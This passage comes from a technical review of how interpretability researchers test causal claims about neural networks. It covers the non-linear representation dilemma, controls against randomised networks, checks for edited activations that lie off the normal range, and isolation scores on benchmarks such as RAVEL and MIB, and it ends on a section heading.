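They also followed the 410-million-parameter model through training. It began to learn the task around step 3,000, but an eight-layer RevNet scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before training. RevNets with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later. The linear map's score roughly followed the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end.

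None of these networks is known to have a shared non-linear code. The experiments show what flexible maps can do to networks in general, and nothing in the experiments' design suggests that networks with a shared code would be safer.

### Missing a variable or inventing one

The researchers call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear map can miss a variable that the network uses, as happened with the 64-number GRUs in the repeat task. But if the map is unrestricted, a researcher can find any variable in almost any network, and so can credit a network with a function it doesn't have.

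Geiger and colleagues say the disagreement is about which operations on a network can count as evidence that it implements an algorithm. Neuroscientists have a similar dispute about how to compare brains with computer models. Some consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive, while others consider them unnecessarily restrictive.

Interpretability researchers had already faced this problem with probes. A complex probe can learn to compute a variable that the network never computes, so high accuracy may come from the probe rather than the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* recounts several proposed remedies, including measuring how well a probe can memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and measuring how much information it takes to describe it. Researchers never agreed on which was right.

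Interventions that use a flexible alignment map don't avoid this problem, though they were meant to, because the map has more freedom than a probe. It determines what is written back to the activation as well as what is read from it, and the theorem's proof relies on this extra freedom.

Researchers could apply the second remedy here by reporting how accuracy grows as the map becomes more complex. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, this measure would favour a linear code, since the linear map succeeded only once the model had learned the task. The study's researchers share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task, so the map may have supplied part of the answer. Complexity is also hard to reduce to one number, because accuracy in the equality network rose with both the size of the RevNet's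 hidden layer and the number of coordinates swapped.

Restricting the maps to linear ones doesn't remove the risk either. In their later work on parasite features, Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can connect two unrelated directions whenever the inputs are far enough apart. Suppose one direction separates two groups of inputs, with coordinates above *d* in one group and below −*d* in the other. A second direction controls the output, which is plural when the coordinate along it is above *t* and singular when it is below −*t*. The map multiplies the difference along the first direction by a factor *k* and adds the result along the second.

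A swap between groups changes the first coordinate by at least 2*d*. If no input lies further than *M* from zero along the second direction, the swap always reaches the other output when 2*dk* > *M* + *t*. A swap within a group should leave the output alone, so *k* times the spread within the group must be smaller than *g*, the shortest distance from any input to a threshold. Some value of *k* meets both requirements if

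*g* / spread > (*M* + *t*) / 2*d*

With *d* = 1, *t* = 1 and *M* = 3, for example, the inputs' distance from the thresholds must be more than twice the spread within each group. This can hold even if the two directions are perpendicular and unrelated.

Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. They built further examples, including one in which a sentence's topic, food or entertainment, controlled the sentiment of its continuation. Restricting the map therefore lowers the risk of false credit without eliminating it, and brings back the risk of missing a non-linear variable.

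### Testing the map on new inputs

The theorem's map memorises inputs, and the usual test on unseen inputs is too weak a safeguard against a trained map doing the same. In the Pythia experiments, no sentence appeared in both the training and test data, yet untrained models scored 100%. In the equality task, the inputs were random vectors, so practically every test input was new, yet untrained networks exceeded 80%.

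The training and test sentences in the Pythia experiments shared some names, so the researchers repeated the experiment with no names in common between the two sets. Even complex maps then failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the RevNet still scored 100% and the linear map did reasonably well. The earlier success on the untrained model had probably depended on the map recognising particular names.

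This is the best evidence that a careful test can separate a trained network from a random one. To run such a test, researchers need to know what a map might memorise and hold that out. This is easy for names, but with a shared non-linear code they would also want to hold out combinations of variables. For instance, a map for the repeat task might be trained on a token in first and second place and tested on the same token in third place.

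However, a map can generalise well and still be wrong. The interventions that made a subject's gender control the verb, and those that found the carry variable in an addition task, both worked on test data that Sutter and colleagues held out from training. Gender and verb number have consistent directions across many sentences, so a false connection between them generalises to new sentences.

### Comparing with networks that learned nothing

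Another safeguard is to run the whole analysis on a network that can't contain the variable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should test their interpretability findings against networks with randomised weights. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

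If a trained network scores higher than each of 20 randomised networks, the *p*-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The paper adds that researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy as a single number, although it depends on a limited sample of input pairs and often on a search whose result can vary between runs.

This last effect can be large. In the Pythia experiments, accuracy often stayed low for much of training and then rose suddenly. The researchers failed to find an alignment for one of five versions of the 410-million-parameter model with different random seeds, which they attribute mainly to poor training of the map. A low score on one untrained network may therefore mean only that the search stopped too early, which would make the trained network look better by comparison.

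When untrained models score 100%, as in the first Pythia experiments, no trained model can score higher. The control then shows that the score is uninformative, but the trained model may still use the variable. A researcher needs a less flexible map or a harder test to find out whether it does.

Passing the control is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a network with random weights lacks everything that training produces, not just the variable being tested. The false link between gender and verb number relies on a direction that controls verb number, which an untrained model probably doesn't have. The false intervention would then fail on the untrained model and succeed on the trained one, just as a genuine one would.

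*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests more specific controls, such as resetting a single block of the network or using a partly trained model. The latter seems especially useful here. Before step 3,000, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model had learned much about language but could not yet do the IOI task, yet the eight-layer RevNet alignment map scored nearly 100%. That result is harder to dismiss than one from random weights, because the model already had many of the features that a map might exploit.

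### Maps that a hypothesis fixes in advance

Researchers can start from a hypothesis about the code and allow only edits that fit it, instead of training a general-purpose map. Csordás and colleagues did this with their scaled token vectors. Such a restricted edit can do little to supply an algorithm that the network lacks, and because it can fail, its success is more informative. But this method can only find codes that someone has thought of, and it can succeed on a network that uses a different code, as it did on the large GRUs.

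The alignment map can change in some ways without altering the meaning of an intervention. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, assume that each variable already has its own block of coordinates and that researchers always replace a whole block. They prove that researchers can then apply any invertible change within a block, however non-linear, and can also reorder the coordinates, provided they keep track of which ones belong to which variable. Any other change breaks at least one possible abstraction.

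In the sign-and-size example, one map might record the size as 1 or 2 and another as 1 or 4, but swapping the size gives the same edited activation with either map. Mixing the variables does matter, as in the hand-built circuit of Geiger and colleagues. Suppose a map replaces one yes-or-no variable, *x*₁, with a coordinate that records whether *x*₁ differs from another variable, *x*₂. Setting *x*₁ to 0 then means copying *x*₂ into that coordinate, so no constant works for every input.

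Some maps that mix blocks are harmless for a particular algorithm. If the algorithm uses only whether *x*₁ and *x*₂ differ, a map that flips both whenever a third variable is 1 does not affect it. The theorem guarantees safety only for maps that preserve every abstraction built on the blocks.

This result shows that a map's non-linearity is not harmful in itself. But it takes the blocks as given and doesn't establish whether the network uses them. Zaghw and colleagues tested it only in a small experiment on synthetic data. They transferred interventions between separately trained autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct their input), and the interventions approximately kept their intended effects.

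Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, put the restriction on the network's causal structure instead of on the map. Their method assumes that many low-level variables, such as neurons, influence each other through a few hidden factors, and it learns those factors from data without needing a proposed algorithm. If each factor also has "anchors", low-level variables that connect to that factor alone, the method can recover the factors up to simple changes such as relabelling.

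Saulus and colleagues checked this in simulations and also examined a network that does arithmetic, where they could judge the result only qualitatively. The anchor condition is a poor fit for a shared non-linear code, and without anchors the guarantee doesn't apply. In the small GRUs, the numbers in the hidden state encode several positions at once, and in the sign-and-size example a single number encodes both variables.

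### Several perfect explanations of one small network

Even when a researcher has chosen the right limits on the map and run all the controls, a perfect score may not identify a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to list and test every candidate explanation of certain kinds. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

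Several algorithms compute this function. One checks that at least one input is true and that the inputs are not both true. Another checks whether only the first is true or only the second. These algorithms have different intermediate variables, so a network that stores one set need not store the other.

Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on the network and found that both had perfect interchange intervention accuracy, each in several different groups of neurons. When they started from circuits instead, they found many that reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and each circuit they examined had several valid interpretations. They assigned variables to groups of neurons without training a RevNet or even a rotation, so the ambiguity doesn't depend on flexible maps, though flexible maps should make it worse.

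The networks are far smaller than a language model and compute only simple logical functions, so the number of competing explanations may be different in language models. The study also did not test for shared non-linear codes. But it shows that a perfect score does not always identify one algorithm in one place, even when the researcher can check every option.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two sources of this ambiguity. First, researchers allow too many kinds of explanation, which they can address by restricting the map. Second, a network may contain several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the behaviour. Restricting the map doesn't help with that, and preferring simple explanations may not help either, because two equally simple ones can be mirror images of each other. The paper recommends testing a wider range of interventions and reporting every explanation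 that survives.

Some researchers may not mind the ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour or help people control it, so several explanations can be acceptable at once. This view is reasonable for someone who wants to change what a model does, but not for someone who claims that a particular subspace carries a particular variable.

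## Tests of whether the edited activation is one the network would produce

An alignment map can pass every interchange test by putting the network into states that no input produces. Researchers can check for this by comparing edited activations with those the network computes on normal inputs. The comparison exposes some misattributions, but it also flags many unusual activations that are harmless and misses some misattributions in which the edited activation looks normal.

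### Mixing two normal activations

Suppose normal activations fill a disc of radius *r* around a point *c*. One input gives *c* + (*r*, 0) and another gives *c* + (0, *r*), both on the edge. Combining the first coordinate of the first activation with the second coordinate of the second gives *c* + (*r*, *r*), which is √2 *r* from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Grant and colleagues use this example to show that a swap can produce an activation outside the normal range even when both inputs belong to the same class.

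They also prove which sets of activations are safe, meaning that swapping coordinates between two normal activations always gives another normal activation. In a safe set, copying values that the coordinates take on any inputs into a normal activation, one at a time, gives a normal activation at every step. The set must therefore contain every combination of its coordinates' values. If it is also convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes.

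Two correlated variables can meet the condition if every pair of their values sometimes occurs, however rarely. They fail it if some pair never occurs, as in the spiral codes for numbers.

This result holds for interventions in general, including those in the coordinates an alignment map creates. A rotation can align a tilted box with the axes, but it doesn't help with a disc. A non-linear map can sometimes do more. For example, if every combination of values of *a* and *b* occurs, the map that recovers them from (*a* + *b*², *b*) ensures that swaps yield activations the network would produce.

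The simplified onion code from the repeat task fails the condition. The sequence C, D, E has coordinates of 1 along C, 0.4 along D and 0.16 along E, while D, C, E has 0.4, 1 and 0.16. Copying only the coordinate along C from the second sequence into the first gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.16. These add up to 0.96, but the coordinates of any three-token sequence add up to 1.56, so no sequence produces this activation.

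### A unit that is silent on normal inputs

Grant and colleagues constructed a small network to show how an unusual activation can give the expected answer. It takes four numbers and computes three units, where ReLU replaces negative values with 0:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75*x*₁ + 0.25*x*₂ + 0.5*x*₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(*x*₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₃ − *x*₄)

The network outputs class A if the units add up to more than 0, and class B otherwise. Each class has two normal activations. The class averages are (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for B, so the mean-difference vector from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

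| Activation | *x*₁ to *x*₄ | Units 1 to 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| Second A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| First B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Second B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| First B plus the vector | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Second B plus the vector | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

Adding the vector makes the network classify both B activations as class A. For the first, the change comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive on all four normal activations. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. A researcher who saw only the classifications would wrongly conclude that the vector had worked through the network's normal way of recognising class A.

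The second edit works through unit 1, which the network also uses for the first A. Yet neither edited activation matches a normal one, so a researcher can't tell whether a hidden pathway produced the answer just from seeing that an activation is unusual.

A hidden pathway can also cause errors that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a number *k* that comes from the context. The network now chooses the class with the highest score, and ties go to the earlier letter:

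- The score for A is unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3.
- The score for B is always 0.25.
- The score for C is unit 3 + *k* − 1.

After the edit to the first B, A and B both score 0.25 and C scores *k* − 0.5. The network answers A, as intended, until *k* exceeds 0.75, and then it answers C. On normal activations unit 3 is 0, so C can't win unless *k* exceeds 1.25. A researcher who tested only contexts with *k* below 0.75 would see nothing wrong. Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in varied contexts, but they acknowledge that nobody can test every context.

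### How far common edits depart from normal

Grant and colleagues tested three common methods in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: mean-difference patching, a version of DAS, and the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few learned features. It is also an intervention when researchers put the rewritten activation back into the model, as they often do.

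The main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match another set. For all three methods, the distance between edited and normal activations was larger than the distance between two sets of normal activations. This was true of the DAS and mean-difference edits even though such edits change behaviour with high accuracy. Grant and colleagues stress that this difference doesn't invalidate conclusions drawn with these methods.

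Later work supports the result for SAEs. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared sets of activations using the Fréchet distance, which reflects differences in their averages and in how they vary. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance between SAE reconstructions and real activations was 1.99, compared with 0.22 between two sets of real activations. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the distances were 6.91 and 2.60.

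Requiring that some input produce exactly the edited activation would be too strict a test. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that an activation steered by a mean-difference vector almost surely matches no prompt's activation, because prompts produce only countably many activations. Even an edit designed to match another prompt at one token almost surely stops matching at the next. The proof ignores rounding.

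Nearly every steering edit, misleading or not, would fail a test that required an exact match to an activation the network produces, so a useful test must measure how close the edited activation is to normal ones. But closeness is hard to interpret. In three small models, Mishra and colleagues searched for the tokens whose activations were nearest to the steered ones. In most cases they recovered the original prompt exactly, even though steering had changed the model's behaviour.

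### Harm depends on the claim

A departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. For example, if the next layer multiplies an activation *h* by a matrix *W*, and *Wv* = 0, then *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh*. Grant and colleagues extend this idea to all the later computation, treating a change as harmless if adding it to every activation in a chosen set leaves the output the same.

Even then, the change is harmless only for claims about the computation as a whole. The individual products inside *Wv* may be large and cancel out, so a claim about a single weight could still be wrong.

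Harm depends on the claim in a more direct way when an edit changes the output. Grant and colleagues describe a layer that computes

*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ + ½*h*₃ + ½*h*₄

On normal inputs *h*₁ and *h*₂ are always equal, so they cancel and only *h*₃ and *h*₄ affect the output *y*. The original activation is (1, 1, 1, 1), which gives *y* = 1, and the source is (3, 3, −1, −1), which gives *y* = −1. Copying only *h*₂ from the source gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and *y* = −1, the same output as the source.

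This patch shows that *h*₂ can control the output, but not that the network normally uses it to choose the output, because *h*₁ always cancels it. The dispute about the MLP8 direction in the IOI task was about the same distinction. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice.

### Distance flags and checks on later units

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) automatically checks patched activations in reward models, which score responses during the training of language models. It flags activations with a Mahalanobis distance above 2. This measure counts a shift as larger when normal activations vary little in that direction. The software classes a flagged patch as harmful if it changes the score by at least 10% of the original score difference between two responses, and as harmless otherwise.

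Both rules are doubtful. The average squared Mahalanobis distance of normal activations equals their number of dimensions, so in a model with 4,096 dimensions a typical normal activation has a distance of about 64. Unless researchers rescale the distance, a threshold of 2 would flag almost every activation. The second rule would then classify nearly every successful patch as harmful, because such patches are supposed to have a large effect. Nadaf calls the check a partial mitigation.

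Grant and colleagues propose testing whether an edited activation's departure from normal activations is harmful. They find the nearest normal activations of the intended class, fit a flat subspace to them and project the edited activation onto it. The departure is the part that the projection removes. They add this part to other normal activations and class it as harmful if the output ever changes by more than a chosen tolerance.

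In the small ReLU network, the departures are −0.5 and +0.5 in the fourth number. Adding the −0.5 departure to normal activations changes the sum of the units by up to 0.5, and adding the +0.5 departure changes it by up to 0.25. With a tolerance below 0.25, the procedure would flag both edits, although only one used a hidden pathway.

To compare such checks, researchers need cases where they know which successes are false. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created such cases by adding hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, but an edit could activate them. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off to identify which successful interventions depended on them.

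In one task, the four models continued sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". The table shows how well three checks separated false successes from genuine ones on this task, and gives the range across the models. Each score is the probability that a check ranks a false success as more suspicious than a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Check | Some neurons leave their normal range | All neurons stay in their normal range |
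|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest normal activation | 0.21–0.44 | 0.25–0.46 |
| Limit later neurons to their normal ranges | 0.82–0.94 | 0.39–0.70 |
| Project later activity onto similar normal activity, then limit it | 0.82–0.93 | 0.48–0.85 |

The distance check did worse than chance because false successes were usually closer to normal activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway lets a small edit change the answer, whereas the model's own mechanism often requires a larger edit. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, the check never scored above 0.62.

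The other two checks are applied after the edit. Both restrict later MLP neurons to activity seen in normal runs with the same answer, then measure how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. This works well when the hidden pathway drives individual neurons to unusual values, but is much less reliable when every neuron's value is normal and only the combination is unusual. This could matter for shared codes, because an edit may combine individually normal values in a way that no input does. However, Liu and Chen did not test a known shared non-linear code.

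In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their normal ranges. The rate was higher for a form of DAS that had to avoid the main directions of variation. When it avoided one or four of these directions in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on verb agreement depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. A low rate is reassuring only about pathways that show up in individual neurons, because the same check caught at most 2.6% of the planted false successes in which every neuron stayed in range.

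### Moving edits back towards normal activations

Grant and colleagues suggest another remedy, which is to project the edited activation onto the region between normal activations of the intended class. In the ReLU network, this moves the first edited activation to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are 0, so the network no longer chooses A. They take this as confirmation that the departure from normal activations caused the original change in output.

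But the second edited activation projects to the same point, so the correction also cancels the edit that worked through unit 1. That point is the average of the two A activations, and the network doesn't assign that average to A. A projection that allows averages can therefore give an activation that no input produces. This is a particular problem for non-linear codes, as in the sign-and-size example, where the average of the normal values −2 and 2 is 0, which is not a normal value.

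Edits that follow a curve through the normal activations avoid some of these averages. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tested this on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering along a fitted curve kept the model's outputs close to their normal pattern, while steering in a straight line took them far from it. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found a similar advantage for curved paths when changing a model's estimate of a distribution.

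Luo and colleagues instead trained a diffusion model on a billion activations to learn what normal ones look like. They add noise to a steered activation, and the diffusion model removes the noise to give a more typical activation. This made the language model's text more fluent at the same steering strength. However, the noise can destroy information, and they suggest using the original activation to reduce the loss. More fluent text also doesn't show that the correction preserved every other variable.

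Grant and colleagues try to avoid departures while DAS is still learning its alignment map. For each interchange intervention, they take normal activations that have all the variable values the edited activation should have, and average them to get a target *t*. If *e* is the edited activation, the counterfactual latent loss is

½‖*e* − *t*‖² − ½ cos(*e*, *t*)

where cos is the cosine similarity. The loss falls as the edited activation approaches the target in position and direction. When they added a small amount of this loss to DAS in a 7-billion-parameter model, the earth mover's distance fell and interchange intervention accuracy stayed the same.

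They also tested a version of the loss that is applied separately to each variable's subspace, using synthetic activations with ten classes. Two dimensions determined the class, one with two main values and the other with five, and 16 more dimensions were noise. Training DAS on this loss alone, instead of on the network's answers, reduced the earth mover's distance along those two dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy was 99.7% with ordinary training and 99.9% with the new loss.

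The new loss also helped when the alignment map was trained on one group of classes and tested on another. Across 30 training runs, differences in the earth mover's distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes. But this was a favourable test, because each variable had its own direction and every combination of the variables' main values occurred, so it provides little evidence about shared non-linear codes.

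Grant and colleagues acknowledge that their loss reduces both harmless and harmful departures, and that a smaller departure can still activate a hidden pathway. They also have no general method for deciding which departures are harmful. The loss also needs normal activations with the right combination of values. The dataset for the 7-billion-parameter model contained few of these, so the researchers generated more. If two variables never occur in some combination, no input can supply the target activation.

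In GPT-2 small, Liu and Chen tried a related penalty that keeps the activity of later layers close to normal. On the pronoun task, at least 98.5% of DAS's successes had depended on the planted pathways when some of the pathways' neurons left the normal range. The penalty reduced this share to less than 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty worked less well when DAS had to avoid the subspace the model really uses. DAS then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes still depended on the planted pathways.

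### Normal activations with the wrong value

All these checks can miss an edit that turns one normal activation into another and changes the wrong variable. In the sign-and-size example, the mean-difference edit for *A* flips *B* every time, but it only rearranges the four normal values of *h*. If all four are equally common, the earth mover's distance is zero. Projection leaves the edited values unchanged, and later units that depend only on *h* stay within their normal ranges.

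The counterfactual latent loss can expose this error if the researcher already knows about *B*. Switching only *A* should turn −2 into 2, but the edit gives 1. The other three edited values also miss their targets by 1.

If the researcher's algorithm contains only *A*, the target for a positive *A* is the average of 1 and 2, or 1.5. The mean-difference edit gives 1 or 2, each 0.5 away from this target. Reversing the sign of *h*, which is the correct edit, also gives 1 or 2. The same holds for a negative *A*, so the loss is the same for the correct edit and the one that flips *B*. To tell them apart, the researcher would have to look at an output that depends on *B*.

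## Tests of whether an effect belongs to one variable and one component

An edit can leave a network in a normal state and still change a variable that the researcher meant to leave alone. To catch this, researchers have to measure the edit's effect on the other variables. Similarly, the measured effect of a component such as an attention head may hold only while the other heads stay unchanged.

### Changing one attribute of a city

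*RAVEL* includes this check in its scores. To test whether a subspace carries a city's continent, a researcher runs the model on "Tokyo is a large city", copies the subspace's value into a run on "Paris is in the continent of", and checks whether the model answers "Asia". The cause score is the share of such swaps after which the model gives the attribute of the city the value was copied from.

The researcher then makes the same swap while the model completes "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". The isolation score is the share of swaps that leave the other attributes unchanged. The overall score is the average of the cause and isolation scores. If the model answers correctly without any edit, an edit that does nothing gets an overall score of about 50%, because it never disturbs another attribute and almost never changes the target.

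The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. The table gives the overall scores for Llama2-7B in 2024, on entities or prompt templates held out from training.

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Main directions of variation | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Subspace found by a linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
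| Selected neurons | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Selected neurons, trained for cause and isolation | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| DAS, trained for cause and isolation | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Several methods did no better than making no edit. Ordinary DAS is prone to side effects because its training rewards only the cause score. Swapping values in the subspace it found to encode a city's continent also changed the city's time zone 62% of the time. Adding isolation to the training objective removed most of these side effects.

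Larger subspaces generally raised the cause score and lowered the isolation score. A researcher who reported only the cause score could therefore improve it by swapping more of the activation.

A low isolation score doesn't prove that two variables share a subspace. None of the five supervised methods could separate a city's country from its language, but the model may compute the language from the country after the edit. Changing the country would then change the language even if each had its own subspace.

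Latitude and longitude were also hard to separate, but that explanation is less plausible for them because they are less closely related. They could share a non-linear code, but DAS finds only linear subspaces, so its failure doesn't show whether a non-linear edit would succeed.

The result also depends on the layer. For the country subspace, isolation rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. A researcher who tested only layer 8 might conclude that the model never separates the country from the other attributes.

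All these scores require inputs in which one variable changes without the other. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* notes, for example, that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can establish from that data that a model represents them separately.

### How later methods compare

*MIB* reuses the city task with three attributes, the country, continent and language. Half of its prompts ask about the attribute that the edit should change and half ask about another, so making no edit again scores about 50%. One team entered two extensions of DAS in a competition based on the benchmark, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The table shows each method's accuracy in its best layer of Llama-3.1 8B.

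| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 62% | 53% | 57% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72% | 57% | 57% |
| Selected neurons | 80% | 59% | 64% |
| DAS | 83% | 64% | 70% |
| DAS with a simple non-linear function | 89% | 79% | 79% |
| DAS with a small non-linear network | 89% | 78% | 79% |

Sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons, although researchers train sparse autoencoders to separate concepts. The non-linear extensions clearly beat DAS, but this may not mean that the attributes have a non-linear code. The small network operates only during training, so it may have just helped the search find a better subspace. Arad and colleagues warn that a non-linear method can learn a variable that the model doesn't contain, and call for more controls.

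There was also no gain on the carry variable in two-digit addition, where DAS reached only 65% with or without the simple non-linear function. *MIB* had suggested that Llama might either lack this variable or store it in a non-linear form, something like an onion code. The team did not enter the small network for this task.

*MIB* also tried to separate the position and token signals in the S-Inhibition heads of GPT-2 small. It predicted the logit difference after each swap and measured the mean squared error. The best assignment of whole heads used L8H10 for the token and the other three heads for the position, with errors of 2.82 for the token and 2.45 for the position. Using DAS to find subspaces inside the heads reduced the errors to 2.08 and 2.20.

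This suggests that individual heads carry some of both signals, in subspaces that are partly linearly separable. But an error of 2.20 corresponds to a typical miss of about 1.5 logits, which is large when the logit difference is about 3.5. The result therefore doesn't rule out some overlap between the subspaces.

### Controls that make rival explanations disagree

A subspace can pass a swap test for one variable because it carries another that predicts the same answer. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) designed controls to expose this in their study of negation, *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*. Each prompt gives one or more assumptions and a claim, and the model answers T (true), F (false) or U (cannot be determined). If the assumption is "John did not visit PlaceA", the correct answer is F for the claim "John visited PlaceA" and U for a claim about PlaceB.

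The researchers proposed that models use four variables: the polarity of the assumption (whether it affirms or negates its event), the polarity of the claim, relative polarity (whether the two polarities agree), and whether the assumption and claim describe the same event. If each polarity is +1 or −1, relative polarity is their product.

Suppose a researcher wants to show that a subspace carries the claim's polarity. Replacing its value with the value from a source with the opposite claim polarity should change T to F, but the same change would occur if the subspace carried relative polarity. The table shows how to distinguish the possibilities using further sources when the events match.

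| What differs in the source | If the subspace carries the claim's polarity | If it carries the assumption's polarity | If it carries relative polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim's polarity | Answer reverses | Answer stays | Answer reverses |
| Both polarities | Answer reverses | Answer reverses | Answer stays |
| Assumption's polarity | Answer stays | Answer reverses | Answer reverses |

Doan and colleagues report the lowest accuracy across such controls, because the average could be high even if one control failed. In two chat models, they trained a separate 64-dimensional subspace for each variable and tested each subspace at the end of the claim and at the token just before the answer.

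| Variable | Phi-4 Mini, claim | Qwen3-8B, claim | Phi-4 Mini, answer | Qwen3-8B, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim's polarity | 77.0% | 88.1% | 52.4% | 13.3% |
| Assumption's polarity | 68.3% | 70.2% | 41.7% | 15.3% |
| Relative polarity | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Matching events | 88.4% | 90.7% | 68.9% | 62.9% |

The scores for relative polarity are nearly perfect, but the subspace may carry the model's decision rather than relative polarity itself, because relative polarity determines whether the answer is T or F when the events match. The researchers acknowledge this.

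A subspace that carried both individual polarities would also pass, because swapping both gives their product the source's value. This could well be the case at the end of the claim, where each polarity had a fairly reliable subspace of its own. It is less likely at the answer token in Qwen3-8B, where neither polarity had one.

### Random subspaces of the same size

Passing a swap test shows that changing a subspace can change the answer. To test whether the model depends on that subspace, Doan and colleagues replaced its coordinates with those from random examples, then did the same with a random subspace of equal dimension. Replacing the learned subspace's coordinates lowered accuracy by 35 to 64 percentage points more than replacing the random one's.

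Comparison with a random subspace can't show which variable a subspace carries. At the answer token in Qwen3-8B, the subspace trained for the claim's polarity passed the identifying controls only 13.3% of the time, yet disturbing it did 37.5 points more damage than disturbing a random subspace. The model clearly used something in that subspace, but a researcher who relied on the random control alone would have wrongly attributed the effect to the claim's polarity.

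A random subspace is also a weak control. In an activation with 4,096 numbers, a random 64-dimensional subspace contains on average only 1/64 of the squared length of any change, so replacing its coordinates barely alters the activation. A stricter control would alter the activation by as much as the intervention being tested.

### A subspace that works in only one context

If a subspace carries a variable in the same way everywhere, researchers should be able to swap its value between contexts. Doan and colleagues tested this for relative polarity. The events in the original prompt always matched, while those in the source either matched or didn't. The table gives the share of swaps that produced the expected result at the end of the claim.

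| Source's events | Source's relative polarity | Expected result | Phi-4 Mini | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Same as original | Answer stays | 85.5% | 98.4% |
| Match | Opposite | Answer reverses | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Don't match | Same as original | Answer stays | 13.5% | 11.0% |
| Don't match | Opposite | Answer reverses | 99.6% | 99.9% |

When the source's events didn't match, the swap usually changed the answer, whether the source had the same or the opposite relative polarity. With the same relative polarity, the answer should have stayed the same, but for swaps at the answer token it did so at most 1.6% of the time. A researcher who tried only sources with the opposite relative polarity would have seen over 99% success and wrongly concluded that the subspace transfers between contexts.

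The failure could mean that the models don't compute relative polarity when the events differ, since the answer is then U whatever the polarity. The models may also encode it differently in that case, so that the right edit depends on whether the events match, as the right edit for *A* depended on *B* in the sign-and-size example. The results fit both explanations. DAS was also not trained on the case that failed, so a better linear subspace may exist.

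The researchers also edited the matching and relative-polarity subspaces together. They started from prompts with the answer U, then took the matching value from one source and the relative polarity from another whose events didn't match. Editing both subspaces gave the intended T or F in 62.8% to 98.5% of cases, but editing either alone never did so in more than 12.5%. The two subspaces therefore interact, and testing each separately would miss much of what they do.

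The relative-polarity subspace learned from "did not" transferred more successfully to "never" and "failed to", with an accuracy of at least 98.3%. On ordinary sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset, edits to relative polarity switched the model between U and a definite answer in only 5.2% to 14.0% of cases, while edits to the matching subspace did so in 63.9% to 88.9%. This is good evidence that the two subspaces have largely different roles, though it comes from two models and a selected part of the dataset.

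### States that patching one component never reaches

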